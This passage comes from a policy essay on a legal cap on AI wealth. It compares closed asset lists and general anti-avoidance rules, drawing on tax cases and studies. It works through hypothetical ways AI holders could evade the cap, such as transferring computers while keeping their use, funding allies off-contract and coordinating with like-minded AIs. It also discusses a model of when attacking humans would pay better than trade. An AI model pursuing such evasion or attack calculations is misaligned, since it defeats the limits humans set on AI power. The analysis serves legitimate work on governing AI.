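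Under the redraft, the AI holder with $14 million must sell its private shares, which leaves it with $11 million in cash and bonds and $3 million in computers. The total is still $14 million, so it has to part with $4 million.

| Earlier move | Result under the redraft |
|---|---|
| Timing bills for 31 December | Fails, because debts no longer reduce the total |
| Owning $500 million of factories with $495 million of loans | Fails, because factories are not on the list and the loans make no difference |
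| Selling computers to an associate but keeping the use of them | Fails, because a right to use them counts, even under an eleven-month contract |
| Restricting the sale of private shares | Fails, because private shares are not on the list |
| Dividing wealth among a thousand copies | Fails for exact copies, doubtful for retrained ones |
| Running a company that humans own | Still works if the AI has no legal right to the company's assets or profits |
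| Spending income on lobbying | Still works, because the cap limits only what the AI keeps |

Spending on lobbying needs no planning, and only a separate limit on spending would stop it. The human-owned company is harder to deal with. Clause 3 could extend to everything an AI manages, but then an AI that a pension fund hired to invest $50 billion would immediately breach the cap.

The AI could also give $4 million to a human ally, with no contract, and trust the ally to spend it as the AI would wish. Clause 3 does not cover this because the AI has no legal right to the money, but for the same reason no court would help if the ally kept it. If the lack of a contract raises the yearly risk of loss from 2 to 10 per cent, the chance that the arrangement lasts thirty years falls from 55 per cent to 4 per cent. The redraft cannot stop an AI from having wealthy friends, but it makes the AI give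 up every enforceable claim on them, and superhuman skill at drafting is of little use without a contract. The exception is an ally that is itself an AI with the same goals, which might never be tempted to cheat. If the law doesn't treat that ally as a copy, most of the extra risk disappears.

### What a closed list costs

A closed list hurts holders that were never a danger. An AI that translates documents and has $50,000 in the bank couldn't give its customers thirty days to pay, because an unpaid invoice is an asset and invoices aren't on the list. It would have to demand payment in advance. It also couldn't buy a delivery van, lease an office or own a patent on a vaccine, even though Salib and Goldstein used selling a vaccine to humans as their example of the trade that is supposed to keep the peace.

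The legislature could add invoices and patents, but patents are hard to value, and each addition gives a planner another asset to use in avoiding the cap. It could instead create an office to approve new assets. If AI holders filed 10,000 applications a year and each official could decide 200, the office would need 50 officials, and an AI that wanted to overwhelm them could file another 10,000 overnight. The legislature would probably do better to exempt holders with less than, say, $1 million from the list. The translator would then be free to trade, and clause 3 would stop a large holder from splitting itself into exempt copies, as long as officials could recognise the copies.

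### More definitions, and how quickly to change them

All these features depend on definitions of terms such as "copy", "bank", "recognised exchange" and "legal right to profit", and Weisbach's argument applies to each term and to the ways they interact. Pillar Two offers little reassurance. OECD Pillars, a website about the tax, reports that around 50 of the January package's 88 pages concern a single safe harbour meant to simplify the calculation.

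The best reply is that the effect of an unclear word depends on the kind of list it is in. In a list of forbidden assets it may let the planner evade the cap, but in a list of permitted assets it can stop the planner. Overlapping limits also help, but less than they seem to. If three tests each catch 90 per cent of schemes, and their misses are independent, only one scheme in a thousand escapes all three, but a planner that can examine a million schemes will still find a thousand that do. The cap is protected because most of those would require the AI to give up something valuable, such as its right to sue.

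Another reply is to repair the rule quickly. A legislature could let an agency amend the definitions within days, much as software companies patch security flaws. Pillar Two's rules have been updated faster than most tax law. The OECD issued three sets of guidance in 2023 and another three between January and September 2026. The last set defined "Explicitly Conditional Taxes" and confirmed that they don't count towards the tax a group has paid. Even at that pace, a planner that can restructure overnight could exploit a flaw for months before new guidance fixed it.

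However, closing gaps quickly helps a cap more than a tax. A taxpayer who used a gap last year usually keeps the saving after the legislature closes the gap. A cap applies continuously, so when an agency extends clause 3 to a new type of contract, any wealth an AI already holds through such contracts starts to count the next day. Because the cap uses a yearly average, an AI whose measured wealth jumped from $6 million to $14 million would still take about six months to breach the limit. The AI keeps only the benefit of what it did in the meantime, although that could be serious if it spent the money on weapons or influence.

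Retroactive correction is meant to take away that benefit too. In 1986 Congress gave estates a tax deduction for selling shares to employee share-ownership plans, but neglected to require that the deceased had owned the shares. An executor named Carlton used estate funds to buy $11.2 million of shares in the telephone company MCI. Two days later he sold them to MCI's employee plan for $10.6 million, which cut the estate's tax bill by $2.5 million. Congress closed the gap in December 1987 and applied the change back to 1986, which the Supreme Court upheld in *United States v. Carlton* (1994). The estate lost the tax saving, in addition to the $600,000 it had already lost on the shares.

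The threat of retroactive correction has to be very credible to protect a cap. A scheme that costs $400,000 and avoids a 20 per cent tax on $4 million saves $800,000, so it stops being worthwhile once the chance of correction reaches 50 per cent. A cap would take the whole $4 million, so the chance would have to reach 90 per cent to deter the same scheme, unless the law added a penalty.

Retroactive correction also loses some of the appeal of rules, because a legislature that promises to go back and close any gap decides part of what the law is after people have acted. An AI holder then can't determine from the wording of the cap whether an arrangement is safe, and must guess whether the legislature will later regard it as a gap.

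## The view that caps need general anti-avoidance rules

A general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) is a statutory standard that lets officials and courts cancel the benefit of an arrangement that complies with the words of the law but abuses the law. It is already in force when the planner acts, whereas a legislature correcting a law retroactively must first find the gap and then pass an amendment. Supporters can accept that daily averages and closed lists make a cap stronger, but they doubt that any drafter can describe every scheme in advance.

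David Dodge, then a senior official in Canada's finance department, argued for a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) in 1988, the year Canada enacted one. The legal database vLex's *Budget 2023 Proposed GAAR Amendments* quotes his argument that nobody can foresee every scheme, that "every new rule opens new loopholes", and that narrow rules may catch transactions nobody meant to forbid. He added that a rule against a particular scheme has to describe it, which can help planners devise the next one. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023) cites Dodge's figures for 1985–86, when corporate tax revenue fell $1.2 billion short of the initial forecast, largely because companies had found unexpected ways to use past losses.

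Weisbach favoured standards of this kind. A drafter who relies on rules alone has to find every rare transaction that the rules mistreat, since a planner needs only one. With a GAAR behind the rules, a court has to consider only the transactions that somebody tries. If taxpayers expect to lose, such transactions will stay rare. This works only if officials find the schemes and courts are willing to cancel them.

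A GAAR could also distinguish cases that a definition cannot. The redrafted cap could not cover an AI that runs a human-owned company without also covering one that a pension fund had hired to invest its money. Under a GAAR, a court could count money that an AI had moved into the company to escape the cap, but not the money managed by the pension fund's AI, which did not take the job to avoid the cap.

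### How the main tests work

The United States has no statutory general anti-avoidance rule for income tax as a whole, but it has the economic substance doctrine. *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* (Preng, Webber and Vasquez, 2026) traces the doctrine to *Gregory v. Helvering*. Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010 as section 7701(o). A transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, and the taxpayer must have "a substantial purpose" for it, in both cases apart from federal income tax effects (statute quoted in *Tax Planning in the Economic Substance Era*, by the law firm Klehr Harrison, 2023).

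A case described in Tax Controversy 360's *Section 7701(o)* illustrates both conditions. The company LGI conceded that the first three steps of its plan had not meaningfully changed its economic position. It argued that these steps were "in furtherance" of Belgian company law, but the court found that LGI had not explained how they helped it comply. The court added that an action can further an end without having that end as a substantial purpose.

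The two conditions apply only where the doctrine is "relevant". Jellum (2015) points out in *Dodging the Taxman* that Congress did not define this word, so the courts must decide when the doctrine is relevant. The penalty is 20 per cent of the underpaid tax, or 40 per cent if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the transaction, according to the New York State Bar Association Tax Section's *Report on Codification of the Economic Substance Doctrine* (2011). It is a strict-liability penalty, so good faith is no defence, whereas Jellum notes that taxpayers can often escape ordinary penalties by showing that they relied on a lawyer's opinion. The accounting firm Crowe's *Codified Economic Substance* reports that since 2022 US tax officials have not needed an executive's approval to invoke the doctrine, and that its use appears to be rising.

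The doctrine's weakness when applied to a cap is that its conditions concern the transaction, not the law that the transaction exploits. Choi (2019), in *The Substantive Canons of Tax Law*, criticises anti-abuse tests for ignoring the statute at issue, and proposes turning them into presumptions that a taxpayer could rebut by pointing to the statute's text or purpose. In Ann and Ben's mixing bowl, for example, the result could depend on whether a court regards the whole swap or only the partnership in the middle as the transaction. The swap changes Ann's economic position, because she ends up with shares instead of land, but the partnership had no use except to postpone tax.

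Canadian judges have to compare the transaction with the law. Section 245 of the Government of Canada's *Income Tax Act* (1985) has three steps:

1. There must be a tax benefit, such as a reduction or deferral of tax.
2. The benefit must come from an avoidance transaction, which depends on the purposes behind it.
3. The transaction must misuse the provisions that the taxpayer relied on, or abuse them when read as a whole.

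As the Supreme Court of Canada explains, the taxpayer has to disprove the tax benefit or prove a genuine non-tax purpose, while the government has to prove clear abuse. Judges decide whether there was abuse by working out the provision's rationale (its "object, spirit and purpose") from its text, context and history, then comparing that rationale with what the transaction achieved.

Parliament strengthened section 245 in 2024. Under the earlier version, a transaction did not count as avoidance if the taxpayer had arranged it "primarily for bona fide purposes" other than the tax benefit. It now counts if the tax benefit was one of its main purposes, so a company with strong business and tax reasons may no longer pass this test. A serious lack of economic substance now tends to indicate abuse. Judges may find such a lack where the taxpayer's chances of profit and loss stay essentially the same,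 or where the expected tax benefit exceeds the expected non-tax return.

The amendments also add a penalty of 25 per cent of the tax benefit. It does not apply if the taxpayer reported the transaction under the Act's disclosure rules, or reasonably relied on official guidance or a court decision about an almost identical one. Officials also get three more years to reassess some cases, according to the Parliament of Canada's summary of the bill. The accounting firm Doane Grant Thornton, in *Significant changes to GAAR* (2024), expects the amendments to make it easier for the revenue agency to deny benefits. The effect may be smaller than the firm expects. Ton-That (2024), in *IC 88-2 and new GAAR*, an internal document of the revenue agency, reviewed the agency's published examples against the amended section and concluded that none of the outcomes changed.

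The United Kingdom's GAAR, in the Finance Act 2013, is deliberately narrower. Officials must show that it would be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was a main purpose of the arrangement, and that the arrangement is abusive, meaning that it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the tax provisions. This "double reasonableness" test requires a judge who thinks the arrangement unreasonable to let it stand if a reasonable person could think otherwise. The judge considers whether the result fits the policy of the provisions, whether the steps were contrived or abnormal, and whether the taxpayer meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law. Following an established practice that officials had accepted counts in the taxpayer's favour.

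British officials normally have to consult an independent Advisory Panel before they use the general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR). Three of its members give an opinion on whether the arrangement was a reasonable course of action. A court that later hears the case must take the opinion into account but need not follow it. Since 2016, a taxpayer who loses under the GAAR has faced a penalty of 60 per cent of the tax advantage.

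Australia's general anti-avoidance rule, Part IVA of the Income Tax Assessment Act 1936, applies only if someone took part in a scheme for the dominant purpose of getting a tax benefit. Courts infer that purpose from eight listed matters, including how the parties carried out the scheme, the difference between its form and substance, its timing, and the changes it made to their finances. The taxpayer's actual thinking does not settle the question, which could matter for an AI holder whose motives are hard to prove. Article 6 of the European Union's Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive requires member states, when calculating corporate tax, to ignore arrangements that are not genuine and for which a main purpose is to gain a tax advantage that defeats the object or purpose of the law.

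The penalties in these laws matter because cancelling a benefit does not deter a planner who can devise schemes at almost no cost. If a scheme costs nothing to try and failure only puts the planner back where it started, any chance of success makes it worth trying. With a penalty rate of *r*, a planner who cares only about money will not try a scheme if the chance of cancellation exceeds 1/(1 + *r*).

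| Penalty, as a share of the benefit | Chance of cancellation needed to deter a costless scheme |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 20% (United States, disclosed) | 83% |
| 25% (Canada, undisclosed) | 80% |
| 40% (United States, undisclosed) | 71% |
| 60% (United Kingdom) | 62.5% |

Even the British penalty rate deters such a planner only if officials detect and defeat nearly two-thirds of its schemes. Canada charges no GAAR penalty on a disclosed transaction, so a planner there could report every scheme it tried and risk losing only the benefit.

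### Deans Knight

*Deans Knight* is the closest example of a court using a GAAR to protect a numerical limit. Canadian companies can carry a business loss forward for up to 20 years and deduct it from later profits. To stop profitable businesses from buying failed companies for their losses, section 111(5) of the Income Tax Act ends the deduction when someone acquires control of the company, unless the company carries on the same or a similar business. The courts had long taken "control" to mean legal control, which generally requires enough shares to elect a majority of the board, so an investor who goes from 49 to 51 per cent of the votes gains control.

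Forbes Medi-Tech, a Canadian company that did drug research and made food additives, had nearly $90 million of unused losses and other tax deductions and credits at the end of 2007. It had no profits to set them against, and in November of that year it had only enough cash for six more months. Its finance chief told the board that the company could get 4 to 4.5 cents on the dollar for these tax benefits, or about $3.5 million to $4 million.

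The venture capital firm Matco agreed to pay about $3.8 million for a deal that gave it less than a majority of the votes in Forbes. Forbes moved its assets and debts into a new parent company, keeping little except its tax deductions. Matco paid the first $3 million for a debenture, a form of loan, which it could convert into 35 per cent of Forbes's voting shares and all of its non-voting shares, together 79 per cent of the equity. Matco also guaranteed the parent at least $800,000 for the other 65 per cent of the votes, and would owe the money even if the parent never had a chance to sell them. In the meantime, Forbes could not issue shares, pay dividends, change its by-laws or sign contracts without Matco's consent. It could do nothing except consider the new business that Matco would find for it.

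The planners also had to keep the agreement itself from transferring legal control, which an agreement among all of a company's shareholders can do in Canada. Matco's managing director therefore bought 100 shares through a holding company that did not sign the agreement, so not every shareholder was a party to it.

In 2009 Forbes, by then renamed Deans Knight, sold just over $100 million of shares to the public and invested the money in high-yield corporate debt. Matco converted its debenture into shares worth more than $4 million at the offer price, and a related company bought the parent's remaining shares for the guaranteed sum. Over the next four tax years Deans Knight deducted nearly $65 million of the old losses and expenses. At an assumed 25 per cent tax rate, that would have saved it about $16 million.

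The government refused the deductions. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, both sides accepted that nobody had acquired legal control and that the transactions were tax avoidance, so the only question was whether they were abusive. The Tax Court had found no abuse because Matco lacked "effective control", but the Federal Court of Appeal had disagreed because it thought Matco had "actual control". The Supreme Court ruled for the government by seven to one.

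Justice Rowe, for the majority, thought that both lower courts had replaced Parliament's test of legal control with another test, when they should have asked why Parliament chose to have a test. Parliament used legal control as a means to stop unrelated parties from acquiring companies in order to deduct the companies' losses against the income of a different business. After the transactions, Deans Knight had new assets, new shareholders and a new business, and only its tax deductions linked it to the old drug company. Matco's contract gave it what a majority shareholder gets from votes, including a say over who sat on the board and a veto over most of what the board could do. Forbes could in theory have refused the new business, but Matco would then have been released from paying the $800,000, which Forbes's parent badly needed.

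Justice Côté, who dissented, thought the majority had overridden Parliament. Since 1988 the Income Tax Act has contained a separate phrase for control in fact, but Parliament did not use it in section 111(5). She argued that if a careful drafter leaves a highly foreseeable gap, the gap is probably intentional and using it is not abuse. She cited *Alta Energy* (2021), in which the Supreme Court refused to apply the GAAR to a Luxembourg company because Canada had deliberately left an exemption in its tax treaty unguarded. She also wrote that "functional equivalence", Rowe's term for what Matco had obtained, had no known boundaries. She thought the majority had disregarded the trial judge's finding that the parent had a real choice about selling its shares.

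Côté explains well why Parliament chose legal control, which makes ordinary deals cheaper and safer. She is less convincing on whether Parliament meant to allow the trade in losses, since Parliament had tightened the restrictions on that trade several times. Suarez, Goldbach and Egberts, who represented the Canadian Chamber of Commerce in *Deans Knight*, read the majority as keeping legal control as the threshold for abuse. This is hard to reconcile with Rowe's statement that the question was not whether Matco had legal control or met some other test. He did say that not every deal that stops short of legal control is abusive, but planners can no longer assume that stopping short of it is enough.

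### The AI's computers under the Canadian and British tests

The $10 million cap on property an AI holds legal title to resembles the control test in *Deans Knight*, and an AI could get around it in a similar way. In the December example, the AI gave its $3 million of computers to an associate's company in return for a contract to keep using them, which helped bring its measured net assets down to $7.6 million. Suppose the cap came with a GAAR copied from Canada or Britain, with "advantage under the cap" in place of "tax advantage".

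A court using the Canadian test would find a benefit, since $3 million had left the calculation. It would probably also find that escaping the cap was a main purpose, because a business that disposes of $3 million of equipment normally wants cash for it. Whether there was abuse would depend on the cap's purpose. If judges thought the cap was meant to limit AI economic power, the contract would frustrate that purpose, because the AI would still run the same programs on the same machines. The contract also has little economic substance. The AI keeps nearly all the value of the computers and loses most of it if they break down, though it now also bears the risk that the associate goes bankrupt. The court could treat the computers as still belonging to the AI, which would bring its net assets to $10.6 million and put it over the limit.

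The AI's best defence would be *Canada Trustco* (2005), which Côté relied on in her dissent. In that case the Supreme Court refused to use the GAAR to interpret "cost" as "amount economically at risk", because cost was already a well-understood legal concept. An AI holder could argue that owning a computer is also a well-understood legal concept.

A court using the British test would probably cancel the arrangement too. Transferring $3 million of equipment in return for a contract to keep using it is contrived, it exploits the drafter's reliance on legal title, and few people would call it a reasonable response to a cap on wealth.

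The two tests could give different results if the AI did something more ordinary. Suppose it needs another $3 million worth of computers and leases them for three years from an independent firm instead of buying them. Leasing costs $100,000 more, and the AI's records show that it accepted the extra cost mainly to stay under the cap. Canadian judges would have to decide for themselves what the cap was for. If they thought it was meant to limit the resources an AI can use, they could find that the lease frustrated this purpose and cancel its benefit.

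Under the British test, the AI could reply that thousands of businesses lease computers, and that a legislature that capped ownership may have meant to allow leasing. Even a judge who disagreed might have to accept that a reasonable person could hold this view. The AI's position would be stronger if officials had accepted such leases before. The government might also have found *Deans Knight* harder to win in Britain. A Tax Court judge and a Supreme Court judge saw no abuse in that case, which suggests that a reasonable person could take that view, although they were applying a different test.

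The Canadian requirement that abuse be clear narrows this difference but probably does not remove it. A British-style cap would also depend heavily on its advisory panel. AI holders would have none of the generations of practice that tax advisers draw on when they argue about what is reasonable, so the panel's first few opinions might largely decide what counted as normal.

### Writing a purpose into a cap

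A GAAR cannot work unless judges can identify the purpose of the underlying law. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce's *GAAR Submission May 3* (2023) quotes Dodge as writing that the "object and spirit of the relevant provisions" should decide whether a tax-motivated transaction is legitimate. The Supreme Court of Canada does not allow judges to rely on their own view of what tax law ought to do, or on a general policy with no basis in the provisions. In *Deans Knight*, judges could instead use a minister's 1963 explanation to Parliament of the restriction on losses, a royal commission's 1966 discussion of it, and the principle underlying the whole Act that taxpayers pay tax on their own income.

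A new cap on AI wealth would have no such history, and the $10 million figure gives little indication of the cap's purpose. The cap might exist to limit AI influence, to prevent AIs from becoming much richer than people, or to keep important machines in human hands so that someone can switch them off. The same arrangement can serve one of these purposes and undermine another. Leasing computers from a human-owned firm could defeat a cap on influence, but it would serve the aim of keeping the machines in human hands. An AI that gives $4 million to a hospital every December fits the aim of preventing great AI fortunes, but the gifts could also give it influence, because a hospital that hopes for another $4 million next year may be keen to please the donor.

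The legislature would therefore have to choose, and put its choice in the statute. For a cap on influence, it might write:

> The purpose of this Act is to limit the resources that an AI holder can direct towards its own goals, whatever the legal form of its power over them. The definitions in this Act serve that purpose, but the purpose extends beyond them. An AI holder does not defeat the purpose by earning less, or by giving property away and keeping no influence over its use.

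The second sentence responds to Côté. The gap between owning a computer and controlling it is so easy to foresee that a judge who shared her approach would assume the legislature had left it open on purpose. The last sentence protects AIs that comply in ways the legislature wants, much as Canada's GAAR preserves tax benefits that Parliament contemplated. It does not mention spending, so judges would have to guess whether an AI that spent its whole income on lobbying had abused the cap.

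Other laws could undermine the purpose clause. If a legislature permitted the A-corps that Arbel and colleagues propose, it would be approving a way for AIs to direct wealth without owning it. An AI holder could then cite *Alta Energy* and argue that the legislature meant to exempt this wealth from the cap. The statute would need to distinguish an A-corp that serves its human owners from one that an AI has funded with its own money.

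The legislature also has to define the benefit that a court can cancel. In tax, the obvious measure is the amount of tax saved. In the December example, the benefit could be the $3 million that the contract removed from the calculation, or the $600,000 by which the AI exceeds the cap once that sum is restored. A 60 per cent penalty would be $1.8 million on the first figure and $360,000 on the second. If the AI forfeits only the excess, the smaller penalty brings its total loss to $960,000, less than a third of what it tried to shelter.

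A GAAR enacted by the legislature would be safer from legal challenge than one issued by an agency. In 1994 the US Treasury issued a regulation that lets officials recast any partnership transaction inconsistent with the "intent" of the partnership tax rules. Jellum argues that the regulation is unconstitutional because Congress never gave the Treasury power to tell people how to interpret statutes or to codify judges' anti-abuse doctrines. Whether or not she is right, an AI holder with a fortune at stake would have strong reason to make the same argument against an agency's GAAR.

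Even a well-written general anti-avoidance rule applies only where there is an arrangement to cancel. The Canadian definition of a transaction includes any "arrangement or event", so it could cover a $4 million gift to a human ally with no contract, if officials could show what the gift was for. It would not help against two AI holders that have the same goals and $10 million each, because they could support the same causes for years without making an agreement or moving money between them, and a court would have no transaction to examine.

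## The view that open standards harm compliant holders

A general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) applies to every AI holder, including those that want to obey the cap. Critics argue that an honest holder can't know how much it may own until a court decides, and that officials can exploit this doubt to take wealth the legislature meant it to keep. The objection matters even to people who don't care about AIs, because a holder may stay far below the limit and give up trade the legislature didn't want to prevent, or may find the limit too vague to bother with and defeat the cap.

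### Official discretion and the written law

Some US judges have refused to let officials look past the words of a tax statute. Nielsen, in *Textualism Without Tax Shelters*, discusses *Summa Holdings v. Commissioner* (2017), in which a family combined a tax break for exporters who use a special kind of company with an unrelated exemption for growth in a retirement account called a Roth IRA. The law caps what a person may pay into a Roth IRA each year, but the family used the export company to put in far more. The appeal court accepted that Congress may not have intended this result, but held that the code allowed it. It objected that anti-abuse doctrines gave officials "sweeping authority" to recharacterise transactions, so that taxpayers could no longer rely on the written law. Two other appeal courts largely adopted its reasoning.

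Two years later, in *Hawk v. Commissioner*, the same court let officials recharacterise a different transaction that had also produced an unexpected windfall. It explained that judges may use anti-abuse doctrines to settle unclear facts, but not unclear law. Nielsen rejects this distinction and argues that the doctrines can also help judges interpret a provision's words in light of the whole act. Until courts agree, an AI holder that has given up title to its computers but can still use them would have to guess whether "owning" them is a question of fact or of law.

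GAARs also work only against holders. Officials can use the cap's purpose to cancel a benefit that its words allow, but a harmless AI with $11 million in savings can't use that purpose to escape the cap. A legislature could let courts excuse harmless breaches, but planners would then have a second standard to argue about.

A test that depends on motives can also treat identical conduct differently. Suppose two AI holders lease the same computers for three years, and each pays $100,000 more than buying them would have cost. One expects better chips to come out soon, and the other wants to stay under the cap. A court might cancel the benefit of only the second lease. The first holder is safe if it can prove its reasons, but an honest holder with poor records could lose a case that a dishonest holder with carefully written records would win.

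The answer may also come very late. Deans Knight sold its shares to the public in 2009, and the Supreme Court of Canada did not finally refuse its deductions until 2023.

### A four-to-three decision

Judges can disagree about avoidance even when they have all the facts. In the High Court of Australia's *Commissioner of Taxation v PepsiCo Inc* (2025), PepsiCo and a related company had agreements under which an Australian firm bottled and sold their drinks. The agreements licensed intellectual property to the bottler without charging a royalty. Tax officials argued that part of what the bottler paid for drink concentrate was really a royalty, on which withholding tax was due. Their alternative claim was for diverted profits tax, an anti-avoidance tax. That claim depended partly on whether the principal purpose of a scheme was to obtain a tax benefit (Johnson Winter Slattery, 2025).

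The court ruled for PepsiCo by four to three. Pasialis and Wang (2025) write in *High Court confirms no royalty withholding tax and no diverted profits tax* that the anti-avoidance claim failed because there was no "reasonable alternative postulate", meaning another deal the parties might reasonably have made, against which the court could measure a tax benefit. The majority also found that no part of the price was a royalty. The accounting firm EY (2025) notes that all seven judges agreed that PepsiCo and its related company had not received or derived the payments, so royalty withholding tax was not due in any case. The split therefore mattered only for the anti-avoidance tax, where the result would have reversed if one judge in the majority had sided with the officials.

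A court applying a GAAR to an AI's lease would have to make a similar comparison. The lease kept $3 million out of the calculation if the AI would otherwise have bought the computers, but gave it no benefit under the cap if it would otherwise have gone without them. The AI might not know which it would have done. Still, a close vote in a country's highest court is weak evidence about ordinary cases, because easy disputes rarely get that far. An AI with $2 million in a bank, for example, would face little risk from a GAAR.

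### Too much caution and too little

An uncertain limit gives holders two conflicting incentives. A holder that might escape punishment has less reason to obey. But a holder that reduces its wealth also reduces its chance of punishment, so it may cut back further than the law intends. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed mathematically that either effect can be stronger, even for people who are indifferent to risk. Their earlier paper, *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984), discussed what this means for the law.

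With a fixed penalty, their model is:

> expected gain = B(x) − K × F(x)

Here *x* is the wealth the holder keeps, B(*x*) is what it gains by keeping that much, K is the penalty, and F(*x*) is the chance a court finds the holder in breach. The holder keeps more wealth as long as the extra gain is greater than K times the increase in F.

Suppose the legislature bans "excessive" AI wealth and expects courts to draw the line at about $10 million. An AI holder has at most $12 million, and each $1 million it keeps above $8 million yields $50,000 a year. Its chance of being in breach rises evenly from 0% at $8 million to 100% at $12 million, so each extra $1 million adds 25 percentage points.

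| Fixed penalty | Expected penalty from each extra $1 million | Wealth the holder keeps |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $25,000 | $12 million |
| $200,000 | $50,000 | Anything from $8 million to $12 million |
| $400,000 | $100,000 | $8 million |

The $400,000 penalty makes the holder stop $2 million below the intended line. With the $100,000 penalty, the holder knows that a court will find it in breach but keeps everything, because the top $4 million earns $200,000 a year. Courts in this example are as likely to draw the line too high as too low, but these errors do not cancel out in the holder's decision.

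A penalty that starts at zero and grows with the breach works better. If the holder pays $100,000 for each $1 million above the line that the court eventually draws, it will stop at exactly $10 million. At that point there is a 50 per cent chance that the line is lower, so another $1 million would add $50,000 to its expected penalty, as much as the money would earn. A steeper penalty would make the holder stop sooner. If the court confiscated the whole excess, the penalty would be $1 million for each $1 million above the line, and the holder would stop at about $8.2 million.

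Even under the well-chosen penalty, a compliant AI that keeps $10 million would pay an average of $50,000 a year, because courts would sometimes set the limit lower. It would get nothing back when they set it higher. Under a clear $10 million cap, the AI could keep the same amount and pay nothing. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), identify this asymmetry as the reason uncertainty makes people worse off when larger breaches bring larger sanctions or a greater chance of enforcement. They think it explains why large, well-advised companies lobby for clear rules and will accept less favourable rules in exchange for clarity.

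### How companies respond to uncertain tax

The best evidence that uncertainty changes what companies do comes from Schedule UTP, a US form on which companies must report tax positions that might not survive a challenge. The tax authority introduced the form in stages, so *Real Effects of Tax Uncertainty* (Jacob, Wentland and Wentland, 2021) could compare companies as the requirement reached them. On average, companies delayed large investments in response, and the effect was stronger among those with more doubtful tax positions. However, the form changed how much officials knew without changing how vague the law was.

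*Anti-tax avoidance rules and the real effects on foreign direct investment*, by Cowx and Kerr, examines laws closer to GAARs. It compares OECD and G20 countries that adopted anti-avoidance laws with countries that had not yet done so. After adoption, growth in inward foreign investment fell by 7.4 to 13.1 percentage points, depending on the type of law. The estimates were similar when the study excluded investment that only passed through a country on paper. Some of the money probably went elsewhere, since investment growth in lower-income countries rose by about 5.8 percentage points relative to richer ones after an international campaign against profit shifting.

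These figures don't show that vagueness reduced investment. Cowx and Kerr studied GAARs alongside transfer pricing rules and limits on interest deductions, and all three reduced investment. Investors may have expected to pay more tax. A fixed formula can also create uncertainty. Some EU rules limit the interest a company can deduct to a share of its earnings, so it knows the formula but not how much it will be able to deduct in a bad year. De Simone, Giese and colleagues (2026) found that these rules reduced investment and risk-taking, particularly among companies with volatile earnings. A bright-line cap of $10 million would have a similar effect on an AI with $9.5 million of shares, which cannot know whether a rise in the market will put it over the cap.

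Frequent amendment also creates uncertainty. *Tax Policy Uncertainty and Investment in Tax Planning* (Zheng, Brown and Guo, 2026) links uncertainty about future tax law to larger cash holdings and lower company values. This counts against the proposal to protect a bright-line cap by letting an agency amend its definitions within days. A vague standard that stayed the same for twenty years might be easier to live with than a precise rule that changed every month. In *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, Muchmore (2016) likewise prefers a steady, moderate level of uncertainty to large swings. He also suspects that arguments for legal certainty are often really about who gains and who loses.

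Some evidence suggests that GAARs mainly affect planners. Cowx and Kerr (2024), in *The general anti-avoidance rule*, found that companies avoided less tax after a country adopted or strengthened a GAAR, with the largest effect among those that had avoided the most. Leung, Richardson and Taylor (2019), in *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance*, found a similar fall among 517 Chinese firms after China introduced its GAAR in 2008, but China also cut its main corporate tax rate that year, so the cause is harder to isolate. In both studies, some of the fall could have come from companies becoming too nervous to try lawful planning.

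### Confiscation and an AI's trust in the law

A further objection, which applies only to AI holders, can be inferred from Salib and Goldstein, who do not discuss anti-avoidance rules. They want AIs to have property so that AIs gain more from continued trade than from attacking humans. This works only if an AI expects humans to keep respecting its property. They argue that an AI would expect humans to eventually withdraw a bare right not to be shut down, because that right burdens humans. Property and contract rights are more credible because humans also benefit from the trade. But confiscation benefits humans at the AI's expense, so an AI has less reason to count on its rights if officials can decide after the fact that it owns too much.

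The effect of a wrongful confiscation depends on what the AI concludes from it. In Salib and Goldstein's model, an AI needs 1,667 exchanges to gain more from trade than from a successful attack. If officials wrongly took a tenth of its gains, it would need 1,852, which hardly matters to an AI that expects to trade for decades. But the AI might regard a confiscation as a sign that humans will soon take everything and end trade for good. If it put the chance of this above 1 in 1,667 at each exchange, attack would be worth more, even if the AI valued future gains as highly as present ones. With the milder numbers in their appendix, the chance could be as high as 40 per cent before attack became the better choice.

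Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the harm confiscation did under the Portuguese Inquisition. The Inquisition used its victims' assets to find more victims, and merchants of Jewish descent were attractive targets because many were rich. Foreign merchants could not recover what an imprisoned trader owed them, so they became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese. An agency that kept the wealth it confiscated from AIs would have the same incentive to look for more. Human suppliers and lenders might also avoid AI holders if a confiscation could leave them unpaid.

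A cap that AIs can get round could also damage humans' trust in AIs. Salib and Goldstein oppose a right to self-improvement partly because humans who expected AIs to become far more powerful might stop honouring AIs' other rights. Humans might react the same way to AIs that kept getting round a cap on their wealth. A general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) could therefore make humans' promise to honour AIs' rights more credible, if an independent court applied the rule and AIs could see that it left ordinary trade alone. Salib and Goldstein already include due process among the rights that AIs would need in property cases.

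### Making a standard easier to obey

Legislatures have several ways to reduce the uncertainty, though researchers have measured the effects of few of them. One is a safe harbour, which protects a precisely described course of conduct from legal challenge. For example, legislatures could exempt from the ban on "excessive" wealth any AI that has up to $10 million in bank deposits and listed shares and owns nothing else. Suppose the fixed penalty is $120,000. Without the safe harbour, the AI in the earlier example would keep all $12 million, because the top $4 million earns $200,000 and leaves $80,000 after the penalty. With the safe harbour, it would keep only $10 million, because the first $2 million of that $4 million earns $100,000 with no risk of a penalty.

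In this case the safe harbour protects honest holders and improves compliance. But it is also a bright line and needs definitions. A safe harbour for a short list of simple assets could be much shorter than the OECD's 50-page one, although an AI that owned a patent or a private company could not use it.

Officials can also publish examples of arrangements they would accept or challenge. Canada does this, and according to Ton-That, its examples remained reliable after Parliament strengthened the GAAR in 2024. A new cap would start without such examples.

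An independent panel like Britain's protects holders against an official with eccentric views, but it gives its opinion only after the holder has acted. If the panel publishes its opinions, they are more useful to the next holder than to the one who has already acted.

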